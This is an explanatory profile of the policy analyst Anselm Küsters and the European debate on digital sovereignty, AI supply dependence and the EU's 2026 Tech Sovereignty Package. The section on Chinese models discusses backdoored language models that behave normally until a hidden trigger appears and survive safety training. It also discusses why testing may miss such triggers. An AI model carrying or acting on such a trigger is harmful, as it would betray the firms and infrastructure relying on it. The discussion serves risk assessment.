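# Anselm Küsters on European digital sovereignty and AI competitiveness

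## Anselm Küsters, the Centre for European Policy and the debate after the Draghi report

Anselm Küsters is a German historian of economics and law who heads the digitalisation and AI division of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank that examines EU legislation from a free-market standpoint. He writes about digital sovereignty, roughly Europe's freedom to decide which digital technology it uses and on whose terms. Most of the cloud computing, software and AI used in Europe comes from American companies, and some from Chinese ones. Küsters considers this dependence a danger to the European economy and to democracy. He proposes to address it through competition, open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, use and change) and more coherent EU rules, without shutting out foreign suppliers.

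Küsters takes part in the debate about the report on EU competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, delivered in September 2024. EU officials have worked from the report ever since, including on the package for European cloud services, AI, open source and chips that Euronews (2026) covered in June 2026.

### A historian at a think tank

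Küsters studied history, German literature and economics at Heidelberg, economic and social history at Oxford and European law at Würzburg, according to *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, his profile page at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the institute in Frankfurt and remains affiliated with it. He is working on a habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies German academics for a professorship, at Humboldt University in Berlin. Its subject is technological change and the arguments over regulating it. From April 2025 to March 2026 he was interim professor of digital humanities in Stuttgart. He has a second post at cep as scientific director of its Nordic office. According to cep, the office works on digitalisation, AI and economic security and also tries to persuade Nordic and Baltic readers of ordoliberal ideas.

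Much of his academic work consists of counting words. For his doctorate, he used text-mining software to search European Commission decisions and court rulings in competition law for the vocabulary of ordoliberalism, the German school of economics to which cep also belongs. In the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory's interview *From market failure to a question of democracy* (2026), he says that terms such as "freedom of competition" and "market structure" recurred in European law for decades, until the language of economic efficiency displaced them almost abruptly in the 2000s. His Oxford thesis applied the same technique to the annual reports of Germany's Council of Economic Experts from 1964 to 2017. He found that the council's economists revived particular ordoliberal ideas during domestic crises rather than using them constantly.

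A count of this kind shows what officials and judges wrote, but not whether they also decided cases differently. Küsters draws the fairly modest lesson that intellectual fashions change the language of competition law as much as good arguments do. The finding helps to explain his later policy writing, in which he treats a concern with economic power as something European competition law once had and could recover.

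cep itself is the think tank of the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, a charitable foundation that the authorities in Stuttgart recognised in 2005. The Stiftung Ordnungspolitik's *Rechenschaftsbericht 2025*, its annual report, gives the purpose as promoting research and education so as to strengthen the foundations of a free economic and social order. The foundation took in about €1.66 million in 2025. Some €1.47 million of that came from contributions, which the income statement records as a single sum, with no breakdown by donor. It spent about €1.45 million, four fifths of it on staff. Readers of the Brussels press often meet a nearly identical abbreviation: CEPS, on the Place du Congrès in Brussels, is a different institute.

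### Ordoliberalism and private power

The foundation's economists ask of any proposed law whether it shapes the conditions under which markets work or tries to bring about a particular result, and they prefer the former. This preference is the core of ordoliberalism, which the foundation traces to Walter Eucken and Friedrich August von Hayek, both professors at Freiburg. The state sets the rules, people act freely within them, and nobody can predict the exact outcome. Direct intervention is justified only if the market has failed to reach an efficient result and the intervention would improve on the market's result.

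Ordoliberalism differs from other forms of economic liberalism in that its rules are meant to limit private power as well as state power. If a government leaves a market alone, one company may end up dictating terms to everyone else in it. Ordoliberals hold that the people who must accept those terms have lost some of their freedom, much as they would under an overbearing state. Küsters says in the Max Planck interview that "private power is just as dangerous as state power".

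That is hard to accept literally, since Microsoft cannot imprison anyone, but Küsters's argument rests on what he calls "behavioural power". Old monopolists could raise prices, whereas a platform company's algorithms, he argues, decide which news people see, which products they come across and whether they count as creditworthy. He borrows the phrase "cloud empires" from the Finnish academic Vili Lehdonvirta for companies that set rules, settle disputes through content moderation and collect tax-like fees, all without answering to voters.

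He therefore argues that competition law should broaden its "theory of harm", its account of the damage a company's conduct does. If only higher prices count as damage, a free service can hardly do any. Küsters would also ask whether a platform restricts choice, manipulates opinion or destroys the open market structure on which later innovation depends. He sees the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms, as a step in this direction.

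An authority can measure a price rise, but manipulation of opinion is much harder to establish in court, and a mandate that wide gives the authority the kind of discretion that ordoliberals distrust in governments. cep's publications are also divided on how far the state should intervene. The foundation's account of 2025 reports that its digital division studied large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), concluded that antitrust action after the fact was not enough, and called for preventive, structural measures. The same division warned against too much state direction of quantum technology. Another cep study, by several departments, responded to President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs by proposing a levy on imported system software, a tax on the revenue that users' contributions generate and a charge for network access. The study presents these as bargaining tools and not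 as a long-term ideal, but a duty on software would still interfere with market outcomes.

### The case for small technology

Küsters set out his own preferences at book length in *Small is beautiful 2.0*, published in February 2026. The title comes from *Small Is Beautiful*, the 1973 book in which the German-British economist E. F. Schumacher attacked the worship of size in industry. Küsters (2026) argues that digital tools make it possible for the first time to bring the advantages of small, decentralised units to a modern economy. A small language model can run on a phone, so sensitive data never leave the device. Edge computing, which processes data close to where they arise, can make a mid-sized manufacturer less dependent on a distant cloud company.

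Küsters first argues that giant systems are fragile. In July 2024 a single software error at the security firm CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, grounded aircraft and forced hospitals to postpone operations, and in October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services hit more than 2,000 companies. He then applies Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge a sound decision requires to corporate boards as well as governments. Finally, he argues that large concentrations of money attract people who seek political favours. He reports that technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by 16% between 2021 and 2023, to about €113 million.

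In his view, antitrust law alone will not undo this. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, but such fines leave a company's scale and data intact, and cases take years while business models change. He cites a count of 191 takeovers by the technology giants between 2019 and 2025, 184 of which competition authorities never examined. He therefore also wants policies that actively strengthen variety, guided by subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level competent to take them. In the interview, he says governments should treat open source as basic infrastructure, give towns and smaller firms money and legal room to try out local platforms, and stop buying from whoever is cheapest. If the state became an anchor customer for openDesk, an open-source office suite, he argues, it would create a market that no start-up could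 create on its own.

The argument is stronger for office software, which a town can replace, than for computer chips. Küsters uses chips as a warning about concentration. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than half of all high-performance chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, which cost around $150 million each. But as he explains, only a worldwide network of specialised suppliers can build such a machine, so it is difficult to see what a small-scale alternative to ASML would be.

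### What Draghi found

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Draghi for his report in September 2023, according to the Commission's page about it. The report is Draghi's personal assessment, and the French edition, *L'avenir de la compétitivité européenne* (European Commission, 2024), carries a note that the text is not an official position. In the preface, Draghi writes that Europe largely missed the digital revolution that came with the internet, and that the technology sector explains much of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States. Only four of the world's fifty leading technology companies are European.

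The second, more detailed volume of the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) contains the best-known number: the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Draghi also reports that the EU's share of worldwide revenue from information and communication technology fell from 22% to 18% between 2013 and 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. American and Chinese companies own all ten of the largest platforms serving EU citizens. He considers the European cloud market, worth about €87 billion in 2022, largely lost to American providers.

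Members of the European Parliament took up the 80% figure in 2025, and it appears in a resolution of 22 January 2026 that IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, cites. The figure needs careful handling because it combines phones, cloud contracts, patents and other very different things, and because it counts where they come from, which is a poor guide to how hard they would be to replace. A country that imports four fifths of its software from twenty competing suppliers is in a much better position than one that imports half from a single company it cannot replace.

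In the strategy volume of the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi writes that American companies attract 61% of worldwide funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. In 2024, he expected that training a leading model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. heise online's *Draghi competition report* highlights one of the dangers he names, "becoming completely dependent on AI models developed abroad".

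Draghi blames regulation for part of this. He counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Many of the laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, which places extra duties on general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power. Limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to assemble large data sets for training. Draghi argues that the effect is perverse, because only large companies can afford to comply, and these are often not European. He put it more harshly in remarks quoted in ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024): "we are killing our companies".

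Küsters shares much of this diagnosis, including the worry about small firms, but disagrees with Draghi about size. Draghi thinks European technology companies lack scale. He wants EU merger control to give more weight to investment and innovation, which would make it easier for telecoms operators to combine, and he advises the EU to help its cloud providers consolidate, as heise online notes. In his book, Küsters criticises governments that want to loosen competition law to raise "champions". The figures on AI adoption are compatible with both views. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI, compared with only 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Draghi sees this as a reason to let firms grow, while someone of Küsters's outlook would answer that small firms need tools they can afford at their present size.

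Bruegel (2024), an economic think tank in Brussels, also found Draghi's recommendations less convincing than his diagnosis, though for other reasons. It agreed that Europe's slower productivity growth comes mostly from falling behind in digital technology, and listed the cost of complying with regulation only as an additional factor. The 2026 review of the EU's digital targets records progress in connectivity and business digitalisation but significant remaining gaps in foundational technologies and computing capacity.

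### Sovereignty as the ability to choose

On its web page, *Digitalisation & New Technologies*, Küsters's division at cep gives its aim as a regulatory framework that defends "European values, strategic sovereignty and freedom of choice". cep links sovereignty to choice, using digital sovereignty to mean the capacity to act freely in digital matters. In practice, a company or public authority must have more than one provider to choose from, be able to switch without ruinous cost, and be able to keep sensitive work under domestic law.

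This test does not require self-sufficiency. A German hospital that stores its records with an American cloud company can pass if another company could take over the records at a bearable cost and only German and EU law governs access to the sensitive ones, whereas a hospital tied to a European monopolist would fail. In 2025, the European Parliament's industry committee put more emphasis on production. The Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* reports that the committee defined technological sovereignty as the EU's capacity "to design, develop and scale" the digital technologies it needs. The committee adopted the text by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions.

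In practice the two ideas are closer than they appear. Customers can only choose among the providers that exist, and if every serious provider of a service is subject to American law, switching between them will never meet the third condition. Somebody in Europe then has to build an alternative, and the question becomes who should pay for it.

How much building that would take depends on the layer of AI supply in question. Chips are the bottom layer. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. AI developers use that power to train and run foundation models, which are large general models on which other firms build. The top layer consists of the applications people use, such as a program that drafts letters for an insurer. A German start-up may therefore sell an application that calls on an American model, which runs in an American cloud on chips from Taiwan.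 Changing the source of advanced chips takes years, whereas changing the application may take an afternoon.

### Main texts, 2024 to 2026

Küsters has addressed these layers mostly in short policy papers, many with co-authors. The dates for 2024 come from cep, and the dates of the two lectures come from the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik.

- 29 February 2024: *Challenges to Transatlantic Digital Infrastructure*, a cep study.
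- 12 March 2024: *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on the market for AI that produces text and images.
- 5 April 2024: *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It*.
- 16 April 2024: *Language Technology as a Competitive Advantage for the EU*.
- 23 July 2025: "The Algorithmic Hand", a lecture in Freiburg on language models, competition and democracy.
- 17–18 October 2025: "Splinternet 2.0", a lecture at Princeton on AI and the crisis of multilateral cooperation.
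- February 2026: *Small is beautiful 2.0*.

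## Europe's dependence on American and Chinese AI suppliers

Küsters has twice examined who supplies AI and on what terms, both times with Matthias Kullas, who heads cep's division for the internal market and competition. In *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they asked of each layer of the market for AI that produces text and images whether size brings such an advantage that the market tends towards monopoly, whether customers can change supplier, and whether a few companies control something scarce that all the others need. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (January 2026) compares their forecasts with what happened.

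| Layer | Forecast, March 2024 | Verdict, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No problem yet, but exclusive licences need watching | Moderate concern, slightly greater than before |
| Computing power | The most worrying layer | Still the worst bottleneck |
| Foundation models | A "winner-takes-most" market | Much more competitive than expected |
| Applications | Emerging risk from large firms and app stores | Growing concern |

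### Chips, electricity and cloud contracts

The American company Nvidia sells most of the chips on which AI developers train their models. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of its software. Programmers control the chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface, which comes with hundreds of ready-made libraries tuned to Nvidia hardware. A laboratory that has built its training software on CUDA must re-engineer much of it to use a rival's chips. The rival's chips therefore have to be better or cheaper by enough to justify the cost of switching.

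Scarce electricity limits the number of AI suppliers. A large AI data centre draws 100 megawatts or more, and several cloud companies plan one-gigawatt sites. The load can also jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts in under a second, which puts grid stability at risk. The biggest companies secure electricity through dedicated contracts with power producers. A newcomer without a grid connection cannot take customers from them, even at lower prices.

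Most developers rent chips from a cloud company, in deals that often cover more than the chips. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI was credits that could be spent only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2024, Küsters and Kullas noted that Google and Amazon apparently sold access to their most powerful AI tools only to developers who used their clouds. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft through a large contract with Oracle, another American company.

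In their 2026 study, Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at between 80% and 92%, depending on the segment. The 92% figure needs correcting because it comes from an article on add-in boards, the graphics cards that people plug into PCs, in the first quarter of 2025. Another source they cite estimates Nvidia's share of AI training chips, the market they mean, at 80–90%. Even an 80% share supports their conclusion that Nvidia is dominant.

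Küsters and Kullas mix two markets in their cloud figures. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon held 30% of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, or 63% in total. Küsters and Kullas then write that European providers together make up 15% "of the market", but the page they cite gives 15% as these providers' share of the European market. Global Times' *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'* (2026), an article by Yao Xu and Huang Kaiyue of Fudan University in Shanghai, also uses the number for the European market and adds that the share was 29% in 2017. European providers' worldwide share is presumably much lower, so the error makes Europe's position look better than it is.

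Some developments are easing the computing bottleneck. Google's own AI chips (TPUs) have become a credible alternative to Nvidia's, and "neo-clouds" such as CoreWeave rent out AI chips in competition with the three cloud giants. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A company content with the model quality of two years ago therefore needs little computing power. The bottleneck mainly constrains those who want to build the best models. Access to the chips they need differs widely between countries. South Korea secured 260,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Britain 120,000, while Deutsche Telekom's project in Munich got 10,000.

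### Data, models and a forecast that failed

Developers have paid for much of the best text. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth over $250 million across five years, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year. Anthropic settled a lawsuit with authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Most European start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford such sums. In November 2025, a Munich court made the problem worse in Europe by ruling that a model which has memorised song lyrics reproduces them under copyright law. Küsters and Kullas still rate the danger as moderate, because developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which other models generate. The Chinese company DeepSeek used some 600,000 synthetic examples of reasoning to refine R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025.

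R1 is also the main reason their forecast for foundation models failed. In 2024 they expected OpenAI largely to keep its lead because training was so expensive. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that by mid-2025 Anthropic had 42% of the market for coding tools, against OpenAI's 21%. By the end of the year, Google's Gemini had caught up in other areas. On some benchmarks, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, shrank from 8% to 1.7% within a year. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, cited in the study, counted 2.2 billion downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that China's share overtook America's in 2025.

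Küsters and Kullas respond to an objection from their own school. Hayek described competition as a process of discovery whose results no official can foresee, so if newcomers such as DeepSeek can upset the market, there may be little reason for the authorities to hurry. Küsters and Kullas answer that models compete only because developers can still rent chips, buy data and hire staff, and that control over these inputs is becoming more concentrated. They therefore want competition authorities to act faster. Their argument is plausible for chips, but their own assessment of the model market proved wrong within two years, which supports the Hayekian case for official caution.

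### Why cheaper models lose customers

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that many customers chose a closed AI model when an open one was both cheaper and better. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models and handles about 1% of worldwide use. As Küsters and Kullas report, closed models accounted for 80% of monthly usage, although they cost six times as much on average and performed only modestly better. Nagle and Yue estimate that users missed out on $24.8 billion in savings in 2025.

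Küsters and Kullas suspect that switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information are the causes. In a second study of OpenRouter, Malika Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem, because they build their data and routines around it. But changing models is easier on OpenRouter than almost anywhere else, so technical lock-in is unlikely to explain all of the 80%. Some buyers may be paying for reliability or support, which benchmarks do not measure. If so, part of the $24.8 billion is not waste. That figure is also extrapolated from a very small part of the market.

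The finding suggests that open-source AI may not free Europe from American suppliers. A European laboratory could publish an excellent model that few companies use.

Küsters and Kullas see the danger growing in applications, where the same habits matter more. In October 2025 OpenAI began to let companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer their services inside ChatGPT, much as Apple does in its app store, and it has added a checkout. Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into its office software. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, tie a firm even more closely to a supplier once its sales or marketing depends on them. Users also cannot take their conversation history to a competitor, and Küsters and Kullas suggest exploring a right to export it.

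They add an argument about cost from the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who model AI as an imported input whose seller has market power. Cheap AI first replaces some workers, who push down wages elsewhere as they look for other jobs. The seller then raises its price, but not enough to make firms give up AI, so consumers pay more and the displaced workers do not get their jobs back. The argument is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions, but it shows how dependence could hurt Europe even if no foreign government cut off access.

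### The dispute over Chinese models

Free Chinese models seem to offer Europe a way to depend less on powerful American suppliers. The Economist's *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it*, a leader of 22 January 2026, recommended them to European firms. It argued that they are nearly as good as the best American models, that firms can run them on their own servers and so do not depend on the developer's survival, and that they are insurance in case President Trump restricts American AI companies' business in Europe. The Economist did not expect Europe to become a great builder of models, but thought Europe could lead in using them.

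Küsters answered the editorial in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*. His reply is undated, but he writes that the editorial appeared "a few days ago", which puts the reply in late January 2026. He agrees that open models are the right course for Europe but objects to relying on China for them.

Küsters's main concern is that a developer can train a model to act normally until a certain trigger appears in its input, and that later safety training may fail to remove this hidden behaviour. He imagines such a trigger in a crisis over Taiwan, with European factories or power grids running on the model. He names no studies, but his description fits experiments in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger and then could not train it away. Those experiments show that this is possible, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek or any other Chinese company has done it.

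An American or French developer could create the same risk, and so could someone who alters a model after its release. Longpre and colleagues found that many users get their models from intermediaries who compress and repackage them. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a submission by the Brussels think tank CFG, warns that thousands of copies of open-weight models are already circulating without their safety guardrails. A firm that downloads a repackaged Mistral model from a stranger takes much the same risk as one that uses a Chinese model. Chinese developers differ in that the Chinese government can put pressure on them, but this is a political judgement about China that testing the model cannot settle.

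Küsters also points to political bias. He cites a *Nature* study in which models that work in both Chinese and English followed the party line more closely in Chinese, and a finding that DeepSeek censors sensitive political topics in 85% of cases. Another analysis found more Chinese propaganda in the answers of DeepSeek's R1 than in ChatGPT's, even on culture and lifestyle. This bias is a good reason to keep such a model out of schools and newsrooms, but it matters much less to a manufacturer sorting fault reports. Küsters attributes the slant partly to censorship of the Chinese internet. If he is right, a European model trained on the same Chinese web pages will pick up some of that slant too.

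### What a foreign government can take away

The Economist had called an American lock-out no longer unthinkable, and one happened within five months. Around 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company then switched both off for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that OpenAI was asked to restrict its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s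 return* (2026) that Anthropic promised in return to find and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use and work on standards for later models.

Kaufmann (2026) writes in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that the order made it clear that access to AI is a matter of national security as well as economics. The order also exposes a weakness in the January study. Küsters and Kullas were right that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard, but all three are subject to the same government. Being able to choose among them protects a European company against high prices and a supplier's bankruptcy, but gives it little protection against the US government.

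Some in Germany drew the conclusion Küsters had warned against. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes an article in the magazine *Focus+* in which the AI expert Jürgen Seitz proposed using Chinese open models until Europe has its own. In August, the Fudan authors made the case from the Chinese side, arguing that a downloaded model leaves Europe more sovereign than a rented American service because it runs on European hardware under European law and nobody abroad can revoke it. They want Europeans to judge risks by testing each product and to ignore "political labels".

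*Global Times* belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in the outcome, but the technical point is correct. CFG also notes that nobody can recall weights after their release. This greatly weakens Küsters's comparison between an American lock-out and a Taiwan crisis. A Taiwan crisis could end updates and shut down services that run in China, but a model already on a server in Stuttgart would keep working. The crisis would do far more damage to the chip supply, because most high-end chips come from Taiwan, and European models need them just as much.

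The Fudan authors' confidence in testing is less convincing. They write that European engineers can inspect a downloaded model, but EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, points out that DeepSeek published R1's weights and withheld the full training data and code. Engineers can therefore measure how the model behaves only on the inputs they try, and they may never try the one that activates a hidden trigger. Tests thus address Küsters's worry about bias much better than his worry about sabotage. A firm can reduce the remaining danger by not connecting the model to the internet or to machines that could hurt someone.

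Europeans also cannot be sure of getting China's next models. China has tightened its rules on cross-border AI deals, and according to Reuters, its regulators have discussed with companies whether to restrict foreigners' use of the most advanced Chinese models. If regulators impose such restrictions, European firms can keep the models they have already downloaded, but the Chinese government will influence which ones they get next.

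### Is Mistral good enough?

Küsters's alternative is European AI, which in practice mostly means Mistral, a company in Paris. He wrote in January that Mistral's models were adequate for most industrial uses and that small models trained for a particular task often beat large general ones. ECFR's *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU’s digital drift*, a commentary from early 2025, also favoured small models for sectors such as energy and pharmaceuticals, but it advised the EU to stop trying to catch up on hardware.

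Mistral has grown quickly since. *Mistral* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that the company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of over €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year before. In October the company presented Mistral Large 4, which it says is competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any other from Europe or the United States. But in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the preview version scored 38 points on a general index, behind open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). It was still the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. Mistral itself claims an advantage over the leading closed American models only in certain areas, such as locating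 objects in images.

A general index is a poor guide to whether a model can sort invoices or draft maintenance reports, and Küsters is probably right about that kind of work. In security, however, a defender's model has to match the attacker's. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, warns that models of this class could compromise computer systems on an unprecedented scale once they spread, and considers Chinese laboratories the only serious challengers to the American ones. However, Large 4's best result was in a test of cyber skills, so the gap may be narrower in security than the index suggests.

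European executives and economists disagree about whether Europe should try to build leading AI models of its own. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, considers it a basic mistake to leave the best models to the United States and China, and Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL agrees. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) contrasts them with Max Junestrand of the Swedish legal software firm Legora, who thinks a competitive European laboratory is unrealistic and wants to build applications on models bought elsewhere. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) similarly argues that Europe has most to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI in the world. It appeared in February, before the American order. Mensch warned in November that both American and Chinese models might soon be out of reach, as Rhein-Zeitung's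 *KI als Kriegswaffe?* (2026) reports. He also profits from this fear, since Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, as Nolan noted in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

Küsters agrees with Mensch that Europe needs its own models but sides with neither camp on size. His choice of Mistral is a little surprising, because in 2024 he and Kullas wrote that Microsoft and its partners OpenAI and Mistral could count as a single "undertaking" with power over the whole market. Mistral now has its own data centres, and Samsung led its latest funding round, which also included the state of Luxembourg and a fund with money from the European Commission. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips, so this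 European alternative still relies on an American supplier. The German government is also buying from Nvidia, through a cooperation announced on 19 October 2026 and reportedly worth a nine-figure sum. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer et al., 2026), researchers called the plan sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software.

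## European cloud, chips and open-source software: the Tech Sovereignty Package of 2026

Küsters criticised the EU's industrial policy for AI well before the Commission presented its largest plan. The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 had a €2.5 billion fund for open-source AI and a large European language model on its agenda. Küsters and Vöpel (2025) commented on the summit in *AI Action Summit 2025*, written for cep, which Henning Vöpel runs. Küsters said that Europe wanted to set the world's standards with strict AI rules but also feared falling behind, and that it risked watering down both aims by trying to be "both a referee and a player".

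In October 2025 the European Commission published the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more companies and authorities to use AI. On its *Apply AI Strategy* page, the Commission encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, and the public sector in particular to "buy European". According to a Bluesky post of 20 October that Küsters (2025) shared, he was glad that the EU had finally turned from discussing risks to using the technology, but he found the strategy a jumble of existing programmes without clear priorities. Three weeks later he wrote that Europeans talk about digital sovereignty defensively, as protection from Big Tech, and have no positive idea of what they want to create.

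On 3 June 2026, after several postponements, the European Commission presented the European Technological Sovereignty Package. The Commission's announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), lists four parts, two of which are proposed laws.

| Part | Form | Main measures | Headline sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed law | A European factory for the most advanced chips, purchase agreements with customers | €120 billion |
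| Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) | Proposed law | Sovereignty levels for cloud services, faster permits for data centres | €200 billion for data centres |
| Open Source Strategy | Strategy | A fund for maintaining software | €2 billion |
| Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy | Strategy | Grid planning, an efficiency rating for data centres | None |

The sums come from Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), which lists another €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories and notes that most of these figures are targets for mobilising money. The EU's own contribution can be far smaller. CADA's financial statement budgets about €35 million for 2028 to 2034, almost three quarters of it for staff, although other EU programmes may add to the total.

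cep responded on the same day. Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas, in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, called the package the Commission's most coherent attempt so far to deal with technological dependence, and found good ideas and serious risks in about equal measure.

### How a public body would choose its cloud

Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), public bodies would normally have to use cloud services that hold one of four "Union assurance levels". The criteria cover who controls the service and its supply chain, where the data centres are, how the provider handles data that users feed to AI models, and cybersecurity. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. For level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement. For levels 2 to 4, it pays an independent auditor and must have the audit report reviewed every year. An authority in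 the provider's home country then checks the evidence, and the other member states have 60 days to object.

Governments would decide which level an activity needs. Within a year of the law entering into force, each government would have to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as health, energy, defence and the courts. It would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign government obtained them or if the service stopped. Level 1 would be enough for everything else.

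A town that keeps its library catalogue in the cloud would probably need only level 1. If a government required level 3 for patient records, a public hospital that stored them with a level 1 provider would have 12 months to move them. The hospital could claim an exception if no recognised service was adequate, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable offer, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. Public bodies may use these exceptions often, because European alternatives are scarce in some parts of the market.

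American providers face a high barrier at level 3. A service under foreign control can qualify only if the Commission has approved the country that controls it. Among other conditions, that country must be unable to force a provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. The United States seems unlikely to pass, given its order to Anthropic less than two weeks after the Commission published the proposal. Level 4 has no such exception for foreign-controlled services. But the Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels, so American companies could still compete for much of the public sector's business.

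The levels apply to the cloud service through which people reach an AI system, but the Commission expressly excludes the system and its underlying model. A ministry could therefore run a Chinese open-weight model on a level 4 cloud without breaking CADA, and the law would not address the hidden triggers that worry Küsters.

### Eckhardt's warning about the failed certificate

Philipp Eckhardt, an economist at cep, assessed the cloud proposals and cited the EU Cloud Cybersecurity Certification Scheme (EUCS) as a warning. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been drafting the scheme for years without result. A security certificate normally shows that a provider meets technical standards, but member states and the Commission also tried to require providers to store data in Europe and be immune from foreign law. Such requirements determine which companies may sell to the state and how much taxpayers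 pay. Eckhardt argues that the scheme failed because governments left these choices to a technical body with neither the mandate nor the legitimacy to make them.

Küsters and colleagues fear that CADA will repeat the mistake. They want the legislature itself to set any sovereignty requirement, after parliamentary scrutiny and an impact assessment. The proposal partly meets this demand. The Commission now agrees that technical certification is unsuitable for sovereignty questions, and it has put the criteria for the four levels in an annex to the law, which Parliament and the member states must approve. Work is to resume on EUCS as a cybersecurity standard that auditors could use.

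After adoption, however, the Commission could change the criteria by delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block but not amend. It would review the criteria at least every 18 months. It could also overrule a government's choice of level for a particular activity. Another delegated act could impose assessments and precautions on private companies in critical sectors, so an electricity company not bound by CADA at first might later have to change its cloud provider without any new law. Eckhardt's objection still applies to these powers.

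The Commission would also settle disputes between national authorities over whether a service qualifies for its level, and it could buy cloud services on behalf of public bodies. Küsters's complaint about the referee who wants to play fits this arrangement fairly well, though he and his colleagues do not make the connection.

Eckhardt also expects broad sovereignty requirements to make public purchasing more expensive and bureaucratic. He would let price, competition and ease of switching decide in the vast majority of cases. The joint assessment adds that cloud prices have fallen for two decades and that most European firms use more than one cloud. This is good evidence against a general preference for European providers on economic grounds, but it is weaker on security, because a firm that uses three American clouds is still exposed to an order by the US government.

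### Two billion euros for open source

Küsters said of the open-source strategy, which the three call the most interesting and least discussed part of the package, that "sovereignty is a precondition for openness, not the opposite". He means that Europe can negotiate with suppliers and rival governments only if it can build and maintain some of its critical digital infrastructure itself. A city with a working open-source office suite can threaten to leave Microsoft, and may get a better price even if it stays.

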